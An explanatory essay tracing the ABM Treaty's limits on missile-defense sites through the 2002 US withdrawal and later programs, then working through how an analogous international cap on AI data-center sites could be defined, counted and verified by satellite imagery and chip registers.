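The large radars were the most worrying part because they took the longest to build. In written questions to Reagan, Senator Jesse Helms called all nine ABM battle-management radars and asked whether they provided a prohibited base for a nationwide defense. Staples replied that the government had not determined that all such radars were for battle management. The radars could technically support a widespread defense, but American officials disagreed about how suitable they were. All except the Krasnoyarsk radar were in places where early-warning radars were legal.

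The draft reply to Helms put the chance of the Soviets attempting a widespread deployment in the late 1980s or early 1990s at roughly 10 percent. It reported no evidence of mass production or secret deployment of the Flat Twin and Pawn Shop radars, and it projected that a nationwide defense would require extensive further construction. These secret estimates came from the same administration that was publicly charging that the Soviets "may be preparing" such a defense. They are consistent with that careful wording, but they give much less reason for alarm than the public charge did.

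The charge was also legally weak. In June 1985 American negotiators had told the Soviets that a country could not violate Article I without violating at least one of the treaty's more specific rules. A collection of legal activities could therefore justify suspicion but could not amount to a violation. The Krasnoyarsk radar was the only large violation on the list, and it was badly suited to the purpose critics feared.

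Soviet documents that came to light later partly support the critics. A 1978 plan to protect the country's main administrative and military centers shows that Soviet officials had considered a much wider defense than the treaty allowed. They never built it. It would have needed new launch sites and radars across the country, and American satellites did not find them.

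## How the site limits ended in 2002

The United States, not the Soviet Union, eventually built the kind of defense the treaty prohibited, after withdrawing from the treaty in 2002. The treaty's limits on sites had become hard to accept because engineers were designing defenses that needed no site, and American planners had begun to worry about countries that might have only a few long-range missiles.

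### Weapons without a site

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it can reach any one launch field for only a few minutes at a time. Keeping one always within range takes a large number of interceptors, which together pass over much of the world. Because no 150 km circle could contain them, the treaty had to deal with them through its separate ban on mobile and space-based systems.

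The drafters also provided for technologies that did not yet exist, such as lasers strong enough to destroy a warhead. Agreed Statement D covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles." If either side created one, according to the nonprofit NTI, the two governments would discuss specific limits on it in the Standing Consultative Commission.

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program to protect the country from a full-scale Soviet attack. *National Missile Defense* (Hildreth and Woolf, 2001) describes a plan for thousands of sensors and interceptors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In October 1985 the administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would let it develop and test some of these weapons in space.

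The argument was over whether a country needed a new agreement before it could test weapons based on new principles. Spring (1991), in *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles*, explains that a country could test them under the administration's "broad" reading unless the two governments agreed otherwise, but under the "narrow" reading only if they agreed to allow it.

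Supporters of the broad reading relied on Article II, which describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. They argued that if the treaty covered only those three things, the ban on testing space-based systems did not apply to a laser in orbit. They added that Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered future technology. Opponents replied that the word "currently" showed that the list could change, and that the statement was meant to stop either side from deploying devices that Article III did not mention.

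The negotiating record favors the narrow reading. Burr shows that the Americans had wanted a definition of ABM systems that would limit competition in futuristic weapons, and participants in the talks criticized the new, broad reading. The broad reading also did little to permit interceptors that would ram their targets from orbit, since those were still interceptor missiles. Spring, who wanted to loosen the treaty, suggested that the two governments agree to count them as systems based on "other physical principles." The broad reading remained official policy under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, and the Clinton administration restored the narrow one soon after taking office in 1993.

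Mobile defenses against shorter-range missiles caused a related problem, because the faster interceptors might also stop long-range missiles. In September 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics agreed to distinguish the two kinds of defense by speed. An interceptor that flew no faster than 3 km per second would be legal if its owner tested it only against targets with speeds up to 5 km per second and ranges up to 3,500 km. The same governments also agreed that the Soviet Union's successors would share its right to one deployment area, but neither agreement took effect.

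### A few missiles from a third country

By 1991 the Bush administration had scaled SDI down to a defense against limited strikes. Spring describes a system with 750 interceptors on the ground and others in space, meant to stop up to 200 warheads. Spring thought a limited defense of the whole country needed at least eight ground sites.

In 1995 American intelligence estimated that no additional country would be able to hit the 48 contiguous states with a ballistic missile for 15 years. Critics in Congress attacked the estimate for leaving out Alaska and Hawaii. In July 1998 a panel led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense, concluded that a country such as North Korea or Iran might have a long-range missile within five years of deciding to build one. The next month North Korea tested a three-stage missile. The third stage apparently failed, but the test showed that North Korea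 could build missiles with multiple stages, which long-range missiles require.

A defense of missile silos had at least some use against the Soviet Union, but a partial defense was nearly useless against a country with five missiles, which could aim at a city outside the defended area. A defense against such a country had to cover all 50 states.

Grand Forks was a poor place for that. Spring wrote that even with the most advanced ground-based interceptors then under development, a site there could not protect the coasts, the southern states, Alaska or Hawaii. He was arguing for more sites, and faster interceptors could have shortened his list. Hawaii was harder because of the curvature of the Earth. A missile flying from North Korea to Honolulu never comes within about 6,000 km of North Dakota. To be above the horizon for a radar at that distance, the warhead would have to be very high:

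height needed = Earth's radius × (1 ÷ cos(distance ÷ Earth's radius) − 1) ≈ 4,500 km

(The angle is in radians, and the radius is 6,371 km.) On an ordinary path, the warhead would rise to less than a third of that height. A radar closer to its path could have detected it, but the treaty confined new ABM radars to the deployment area.

Alaska was much better placed for stopping missiles from North Korea. The shortest path from there to Chicago crosses northern Alaska roughly halfway, so interceptors in Alaska could meet a warhead early and might get a second chance if they missed. Alaska was less suited to stopping missiles from the Middle East, which would approach the East Coast over Europe and the North Atlantic. The Clinton administration chose Alaska for the first phase and planned a second site for later.

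### The proposal to move the site

A missile defense site in Alaska would have been the only American one and would have had no more than 100 interceptors, but it would still have violated the treaty. The treaty allowed sites only around the national capital or ICBM silos, and Alaska has neither. Article I also banned a defense of the whole country from any location.

In January 2000, American negotiators gave the Russians a draft amendment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'* prints the text from a leaked Russian version that the U.S. government neither confirmed nor denied.

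| | Treaty after 1974 | American draft of January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defend the capital or a missile field | Defend the whole country against a limited strike |
| Sites | One | One, replacing the old one |
| Location | Around the capital or ICBM silos | Anywhere in the country |
| Size | 150 km radius, 100 launchers and 100 interceptors | The same |
| Radars | New ABM radars only in the deployment area | One more ABM radar anywhere, plus help from existing early-warning radars |
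| Stored interceptors | No declarations or inspections | Declarations, with inspections in the deployment area |

The draft would have reversed the treaty's emphasis on radars. The United States wanted to connect five existing early-warning radars to its defense, including those at Thule and Fylingdales, so much of the radar network would already be in place. According to the American talking points in the Federation of American Scientists' *NMD Protocol*, a key limit on rapid expansion was now how fast a country could build interceptors, not radars. Stored interceptors therefore mattered more, and the draft would have required each side to report where they were and when it moved them.

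The Americans also tried to show that the system could not threaten Russia. Its interceptors had no nuclear warheads and had to hit their targets directly, so the defender would fire several at each target. In the best case, 100 interceptors would destroy 20 to 25 warheads accompanied by simple decoys, while Russia was likely to keep more than 1,000 warheads with better decoys. But the argument relied partly on Russia's ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack.

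Russian officials worried about what would come after the first 100 interceptors. In June 2000 the defense minister, Igor Sergeyev, said that the United States could easily expand the system. He had good reason to think it would, because according to the American documents, Washington expected the threat to grow and would then want another deployment region, for a total of about 200 interceptors. The draft amendment also let either side demand new talks from March 2001. Keeny (2000), in *NMD Double-Talk*, objected that the amendment would legalize exactly what the treaty was meant to prohibit.

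Clinton also faced opposition at home. Senior Republicans had warned him that the Senate would probably not approve such an agreement, the Arms Control Association reported. Many of them wanted a larger defense, so the concessions that might have persuaded Moscow would have lost him votes in the Senate.

Clinton's lawyers decided in June 2000 that starting construction in Alaska would not in itself violate the treaty, according to reports collected by the Acronym Institute. The Reagan administration had told the Soviets the opposite, and had treated the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar as a violation. Clinton never used the argument. On September 1, 2000, after two failed intercept tests that year, he left the decision to his successor. He said he lacked "enough confidence in the technology," and also cited the deadlock with Russia and the objections of allies.

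### Withdrawal

Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but allowed either side to leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its "supreme interests." The side leaving had to give six months' notice and describe the events, but nobody else had to agree that they were extraordinary.

President George W. Bush called in May 2001 for moving beyond the treaty. His officials said openly that their plans would break its rules, and they did not revive the broad reading. They also said the treaty was delaying the tests needed to find out which defenses worked. In July a Pentagon review identified three possible violations in its test program: building a test site in Alaska, using ship-based radars to track long-range targets, and using ABM and other radars together in a test. Rumsfeld, who was again secretary of defense, promised that the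 United States would not violate the treaty, and the Pentagon postponed some tests.

Russia wanted to keep the treaty, or at least some limits on future defenses. It doubted that North Korea or Iran posed such a threat and saw the treaty as a source of stability between the nuclear powers. Bush and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, failed to agree at a summit in November 2001. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on December 13, and the treaty ended on June 13, 2002.

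Putin called the decision a "mistake" but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russian missiles could overcome any new defense. Three weeks before the treaty ended, the two presidents signed another treaty to reduce their deployed warheads. The day after it ended, Russia withdrew from START II, a 1993 agreement that would have cut offensive weapons but never took effect. This immediate response was much milder than McNamara's theory would have predicted. Russia's reaction may have been slow, however. When Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons in 2018, he described them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

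The construction gave Russia more warning than the six months' notice did. A contractor began preparing the ground at Fort Greely, Alaska, in August 2001, before Bush gave notice, and the Pentagon did not expect to finish the first silos there until 2004.

For most of the treaty's thirty years, neither government was ready to build a site that the limits prohibited. Congress had closed the American site, and the Soviets were slow to fill theirs. Reagan wanted far more than the treaty allowed, but SDI never produced a system ready to deploy. The rules on testing did restrain the Pentagon, and Russia's refusal to amend the treaty may have contributed to Clinton's delay. But once a president was determined to build a site in a prohibited place, the limit lasted only about another year.

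### American defenses since 2002

Bush ordered the military to have a first defense in place by 2004. Over the next few years it installed 30 interceptors at Fort Greely and at Vandenberg in California, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Ground-Based Interceptors 20 Years On*. President Barack Obama's administration cut the planned total from 44 to 30 and canceled a plan for ten more interceptors in Poland, then raised the total back to 44 in 2013, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

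The total was still 44 in the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance* lists 40 at Fort Greely and four at Vandenberg. After 24 years without a legal limit, the United States has fewer than half the 100 interceptors that the treaty allowed at one site. The treaty would have permitted that number, but not in those locations or for that purpose.

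In December 2024, Congress required a third site, on the East Coast, by 2031. A replacement interceptor was supposed to enter service from 2028, but Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that motor problems caused an 18-month delay.

The most ambitious plan is Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025 to defend the country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, set narrower first goals, giving priority to defense against attacks by "rogue" nations and surprise attacks on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Protecting leaders was also the main argument for the proposed Washington site. The Pentagon wants a first version, built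 mostly from existing equipment, by the summer of 2028 and the full system by 2035.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would fully carry out Trump's order, about three times as much per year. The Pentagon had refused to brief the office on its design, so the two figures may be for quite different systems. Money is already a problem. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill, on top of about $400 million in regular funds. In November, Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular funds instead.

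The most disputed part of Golden Dome is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes a constellation far larger than the ground-based interceptor force in Alaska. Twelve contractors had passed initial ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) rejects the whole program as unworkable and unaffordable. If the Pentagon builds the satellites, most American interceptors against long-range missiles will be in orbit, where there are no sites to count.

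## What a cap on AI data-center sites would have to say

AI data centers, unlike interceptors in orbit, have fixed locations on the ground. Several published proposals would have governments declare those locations, but they limit chips, electric power or training compute rather than the number of sites.

### Published proposals

The closest proposal to a site cap is probably a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10^22. It would also move most AI chips into declared facilities so that those limits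 could be checked.

The proposal measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each government would submit a register of the chips with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Governments would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

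Under the draft, a country may not spread its chips over too many places to monitor, and must consolidate further if the agreement's technical body asks, but there is no fixed limit on the number of facilities. In their notes on this article, Scher and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent for not interfering with the other side's satellites. They mention its site limit only in a footnote.

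They also chose not to require data centers to be located away from cities. Many are already near cities, and they think a government could probably shut one down without much harm to its surroundings. They acknowledge that another agreement might treat AI data centers as military facilities.

"Superintelligence Strategy," a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes the opposite view of siting and recommends building AI infrastructure far from population centers. The paper argues that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, so each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. Remote siting is meant to keep that standoff stable, as is, among other measures, giving rivals some view into data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument for critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best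 Option*. The disagreement over siting depends on how a government would disable a data center. Location would hardly matter if it cut the power or corrupted the software, but a missile strike would endanger people living nearby.

The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers each may build. Sites of a gigawatt or more would be declared facilities, with inspections modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. Both proposals use the term "declared facilities," but that number of chips is more than 40,000 times the threshold in the draft treaty.

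Other writers would open data centers to scrutiny without capping them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working alongside staff at laboratories and data centers. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, suggests that governments could require data centers to produce logs of how their chips were used. The logs would alert each side to the other's progress, which the article calls a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities.

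An analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply the count-and-cap logic of arms control to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over inputs such as computing, chip factories and talent. A site cap partly avoids this objection because it would count one of those inputs, computing, and not the AI itself. But it would also restrict the other uses of that computing.

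### An illustrative cap

A cap modeled on the ABM Treaty might have the terms in the right-hand column below. Nobody has proposed these terms, and the numbers are only there to make the choices concrete.

| Clause | ABM Treaty with the 1974 protocol | Illustrative data-center cap |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | ABM launchers, interceptors and radars | Any site with AI chips totaling more than 10,000 H100-equivalents |
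| Number | One area for each side | Ten sites for each side |
| Boundary | Circle of 150 km radius | Circle 3 km in diameter |
| Cap inside | 100 launchers and 100 interceptors | 500,000 H100-equivalents |
| Elsewhere | No ABM deployment outside the area or abroad | No covered facility outside the ten sites, at home or abroad |
| Unfinished sites | Count from the start of construction | The same, if designed for more than 10,000 H100-equivalents |
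| Replacement | One change of area, after dismantling the old system | A new site may receive chips only as an old one gives them up |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, with no added chips meanwhile |

### Defining a covered facility

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an article on what AI policy can learn from nuclear verification, calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)." The ABM Treaty's history supports this. The two governments took six years to agree on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant, and they never agreed on what counted as "rapid" reloading.

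Panda and his co-author, James McKeon, also separate two jobs that AI writers often treat as one. The IAEA looks at what happens inside one country, while arms control verification checks whether states are keeping an agreement with each other. A site cap would need both. Counting ten sites would be traditional arms control, but most of the sites would be commercial buildings, and checking what they hold would be more like the IAEA's work.

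The drafters could define a covered facility by its power supply, its number of chips or its computing capacity. Power is the easiest of these to estimate from outside. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s need about 14 megawatts. But if a later chip does three times as many operations per watt, the same 14 megawatts will support the equivalent of 30,000 H100s. Many ordinary data centers with few AI chips also draw more than 14 megawatts, so a definition based on power alone would cover them too.

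Counting chips treats an old, slow one the same as a new one, and a manufacturer could get around the limit by putting two processors in one package. Computing capacity is closer to what matters, but the speed of a chip depends on the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues therefore accept a measure that American export controls also use:

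processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, this gives:

989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so their product stays the same. Like radar potential in 1972, it is a simple product that both governments can calculate. But analysts could measure a radar's antenna in a photograph, while neither the speed nor the number of bits is visible from outside a building, so someone has to know which chips are inside.

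The threshold is a harder choice than the unit. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 16 because they want to monitor nearly everything. By their estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. A facility just under the illustrative threshold of 10,000 would get there in about 28 hours:

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second × 50 percent) ≈ 101,000 seconds

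A site cap can't use the lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, because a single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips exceeds it, as does every supercomputer. If the limit were ten sites, every university and company with a rack of AI chips would have to move it to one of those sites. A site cap therefore needs a high threshold, which leaves a lot of computing outside the cap.

A cap would also have to address mixed-use cloud facilities, where a company rents the same chips to many customers. A chip that trains a model one week may answer chatbot questions or simulate the weather the next. If the cap covered only training, a site's legality would depend on how its chips were being used. The ABM Treaty's exception for space-tracking radars also depended on use, and the Soviets relied on it for years to argue that their Krasnoyarsk radar was legal. Counting every installed AI chip, regardless of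 use, would avoid this dispute but restrict a lot of harmless work.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to keep AI chips and ordinary computers in separate facilities, which would make checks easier. They concede that this is not strictly necessary and might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building. They would also allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, but warn that other parties may find this unfair.

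### How many sites, and whose

In 1972 equal numbers of sites were easy to accept because neither side had much to give up. Today the United States has a large lead in AI computing, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in an essay about 2028 that democracies must stay ahead. An equal cap would let China catch up in the number of sites allowed. Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, which would rule out a cap that preserves the present ratio.

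Negotiators could settle part of this dispute through their choice of unit. If American chips do more operations per watt than Chinese ones, equal limits favor the United States when measured in gigawatts but not in H100-equivalents. The 1972 negotiators did something similar when they doubled the radius around missile fields instead of giving the Soviets an extra area.

A cap on AI data-center sites would have to deal with private ownership, which was not a real issue in 1972. The U.S. Army owned Safeguard, and Congress could close it with a vote. If the cap allowed ten American sites, the government would have to choose which companies got them, by auction, lottery or political favor. Companies that were not chosen would have expensive buildings they could not use as planned. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center one year late would cost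 its owner more than $500 million over the center's life.

Scher and colleagues would leave large data centers in private hands, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters could move their chips into someone else's facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. For the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Moving chips into another company's facility might work for a few racks. But under a limit of ten sites, the companies that held the sites would be renting space to their competitors, so the cap would probably need rules on access and rent as well.

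### Where a site begins and ends

A circle with the ABM Treaty's radius of 150 km would be far too large to define one site. Placed over northern Virginia, it would cover the world's densest concentration of data centers, which would all count as one site. The treaty's radar complexes, 3 km across, are a better model. A circle that size has enough room for a campus of many large buildings.

The rule would have to cover everything within a given area, not just one owner's property. It might be that no circle 3 km across, wherever it is drawn, may contain more than 10,000 H100-equivalents unless it is one of the ten declared sites. Without such a rule, a company could put up twenty neighboring buildings with 9,000 H100-equivalents each, for a total of 180,000, and claim that none was covered.

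This creates a problem that launchers never did. Two unrelated companies in the same industrial park could each own 6,000 H100-equivalents and together form an illegal site, even though each did nothing wrong on its own and might not know what the other had installed. A government would need to license AI chips by location to prevent this.

Network connections are a poor way to decide what counts as one site. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, chips belong to the same cluster if they are located together, connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or networked to work on the same task. That broad definition suits a rule meant to bring more chips under monitoring. In a site cap, it would weaken the limit, because a company could connect campuses in five states by fiber and declare them a single site. A cap therefore needs to define a single site narrowly, even though it needs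 a broad definition of what it covers.

### The cap inside a site

Without a limit on capacity, a cap on sites would just produce bigger sites. With the illustrative numbers, each country could have:

10 sites × 500,000 = 5 million H100-equivalents

One full site, running for 100 days at 40 percent of its top speed, could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 operations, 1,700 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. A site cap of this size would therefore be far looser than the treaty, and negotiators who also wanted to restrict training would have to write a separate limit for it.

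A cap on AI data-center sites would have to limit the total computing capacity of the installed chips. Each ABM launcher held one interceptor, and adding launchers required visible digging, but crews in a data center can replace old chips with faster ones without changing how the building looks. Verifying the cap would therefore require chip registers, serial numbers and on-site inspections, none of which the 1972 treaty had.

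Chips in storage would need a rule too. The ABM Treaty could leave stored interceptors unlimited because they were useless without launchers. Stored AI chips would be more dangerous if a building with spare power were ready to house them. The draft treaty treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Its governing council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

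### Facilities elsewhere

The ban on everything outside the permitted areas was the strongest part of the ABM Treaty. The data-center version would be weaker because it has to allow facilities below the threshold. About 500 facilities with 9,999 H100-equivalents each would hold as much computing as all ten declared sites. Scher and colleagues would forbid owners from splitting up chips to escape their threshold, but enforcing that rule requires proving why an owner split them. A national ceiling on chips outside the declared sites would be clearer.

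Facilities abroad are even harder to deal with. The ABM Treaty's ban on deployment in other countries was fairly simple because armies owned the missile defenses. A data center in the Persian Gulf might belong to a local company, contain American chips and train a model for an American laboratory. It could count against the country where it stands, the owner's country or the customer's. The owner can hide behind a subsidiary, and the customer can change from one day to the next. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which AI assets and workloads may go in which jurisdictions, and on what conditions. The terms of a cap would have to specify this before anyone could count sites.

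The simplest rule would count a facility toward the caps of both the host country and the home country of any company that controls most of its chips. The Gulf states would then need to join the treaty. Scher and colleagues aim for worldwide membership and would block chip sales to countries that stay out. The ABM Treaty needed only two governments because no third country could build anything comparable.

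### Construction, replacement and withdrawal

Counting unfinished sites worked in 1972 because a launcher was recognizable early in construction. An unfinished AI data center may look like a warehouse at first, and later like any other data center. The rule in the table therefore depends on what the builder intends to install, the kind of question the treaty tried to avoid for launchers. The power supply is an earlier clue. According to the Carnegie Endowment, getting power quickly matters more to data-center companies than energy prices or tax breaks, so they have reason to arrange it early. Governments could require a declaration for any new data center above 14 megawatts, but they would receive many from companies with no plans for AI.

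The cap would also need rules for sites under construction when it took effect. The ABM Treaty halted work at only one unfinished site, Malmstrom, but an AI cap could halt work at many, each with investors and lenders.

Replacement hardly mattered under the protocol because neither side ever moved its missile defense area. AI chips last only a few years, so operators would keep replacing them. Suppose a site at its cap of 500,000 H100s switches to chips that are four times as fast and use twice the power. The cap allows 125,000 of the new chips, which need 350 megawatts instead of 700. The site could then use the spare 350 megawatts to run more chips and double its capacity. Replacing chips within the cap would therefore give the operator the means for a breakout, unless the rules also required it to remove the unused power equipment.

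Moving a whole site would be expensive under the protocol's rule that the old system must be dismantled first. If an idle year costs as much as a year of delay, and the cost is proportional to the site's size, a 700-megawatt site would lose about $3.5 billion for each year between closing the old building and opening the new one. The illustrative clause lets the owner finish the new building first and then move the chips under inspection. The old building would then be empty but still have power and cooling. The Americans insisted on demolition at Krasnoyarsk, but a data-center owner would want to rent the old building to ordinary cloud customers.

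The withdrawal clause would have to do more than Article XV did, because the other side could no longer count on years of visible construction. A country leaving a data-center cap would already have ten sites full of working chips, perhaps with spare power. Requiring twelve months' notice, with no chips added during that time, is meant to make up for the missing construction time, but it would bind only a government willing to wait. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which could make a breakout take a decade or more, but decided that the chips were too useful. They would control sales of chip-making equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a country that built factories as a member could keep producing chips after it left.

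The thresholds would also need revision. The ABM Treaty's figures lasted thirty years, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it was. Under their proposal, the director of the technical body could change the cluster threshold at once in an emergency, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the American and Chinese governments approved it.

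### Where governments and laboratories stood in late 2026

Panda and McKeon write that politics, more than technology, has held back nuclear verification, and they expect the same for AI. By the autumn of 2026, the United States and China had begun to talk about AI but had no binding agreement on it. Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

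At another meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had just tightened its limits on chip exports to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary as saying that one result was an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these reported outcomes limits the number, size or location of data centers.

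In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the most advanced models. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that the speed limit would be a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next, and that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait of its own.

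All five parts regulate what companies do with their models, and none limits sites. Amodei also wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Those controls restrict which chips China can buy, but not where either country puts them. A cap that gave both countries the same number of equally large sites would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's position. Even his milder proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

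Some who favor preparing for an agreement also want more data centers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and that Congress make sure companies can build data centers in America.

Limits on construction have had more success in local politics. In April 2026 the Maine House of Representatives passed a moratorium on large data centers until November 2027, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). Such a measure would apply only within the state and wouldn't limit construction in a rival country. Leahy and Alfour oppose a national moratorium in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, even though their group, ControlAI, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They argue that companies could still build dangerous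 systems abroad or in existing data centers.

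## Can AI data centers be found and counted?

Anyone checking a site cap from abroad would need to find the other side's large AI data centers and estimate how much computing capacity each one has. The biggest are easy to find, partly because their owners announce them. Their capacity is harder to estimate, and a smaller site whose owner wants to hide it might never stand out in satellite images.

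### What shows from above

ABM radars were easy to spot because they were large, and the largest data centers are far bigger. Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center for OpenAI, covers 3.5 square km and had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But the cooling equipment is usually the best clue. A rack of recent AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that has to be removed.

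Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps an open database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together set these sites apart from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Chinese substations are often indoors, but the cables coming out of the building are still visible.

Satellite images are good for tracking construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's press releases. On April 21, 2025, the builder reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still not quite finished in August. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center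 in Memphis, which had permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

Telling whether a finished building is running takes finer clues. At a Huawei site in northern China, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on colored smears over the cooling fans, which appear because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the spinning blades move in between. Water vapor and parked cars also help. Satellites can also detect heat. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, published one of a bitcoin-mining site in Texas that showed activity in the cooling systems and substations.

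In most of these cases, the analysts already knew where to look. Epoch AI learned of Amazon's Mississippi data centers from the *New York Times*, identified the county, searched it for cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

A government could search far more thoroughly. Commercial images start at about $15 per square km, so one set covering all of China would cost roughly:

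9.6 million square km × $15 ≈ $144 million

Sharper images cost several times more, but a superpower could still afford them, and it also has its own satellites. Telling which buildings in the images hold AI chips is harder.

### How much of the world the open data covers

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because the world total is also uncertain. Epoch AI reported that by late November the database had 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

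The count is weakest for China. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which reuses the data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may include the number and size of the generators, the address, and even the blueprints. Researchers have far fewer such documents for China, although a local government's completion notice helped them date one of the Horinger buildings.

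An open database covers half the world's AI computing, but most of what it covers is in a country where companies publicize their projects. It is therefore weak evidence about what a government could find in a country that was trying to hide its projects. American intelligence agencies presumably know more than the database shows.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity in two steps. It first works out the power of the computing equipment, or IT power, from the cooling units outside:

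IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

It then converts that power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

Counting and measuring a data center's cooling equipment can give a very accurate estimate of its cooling capacity. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

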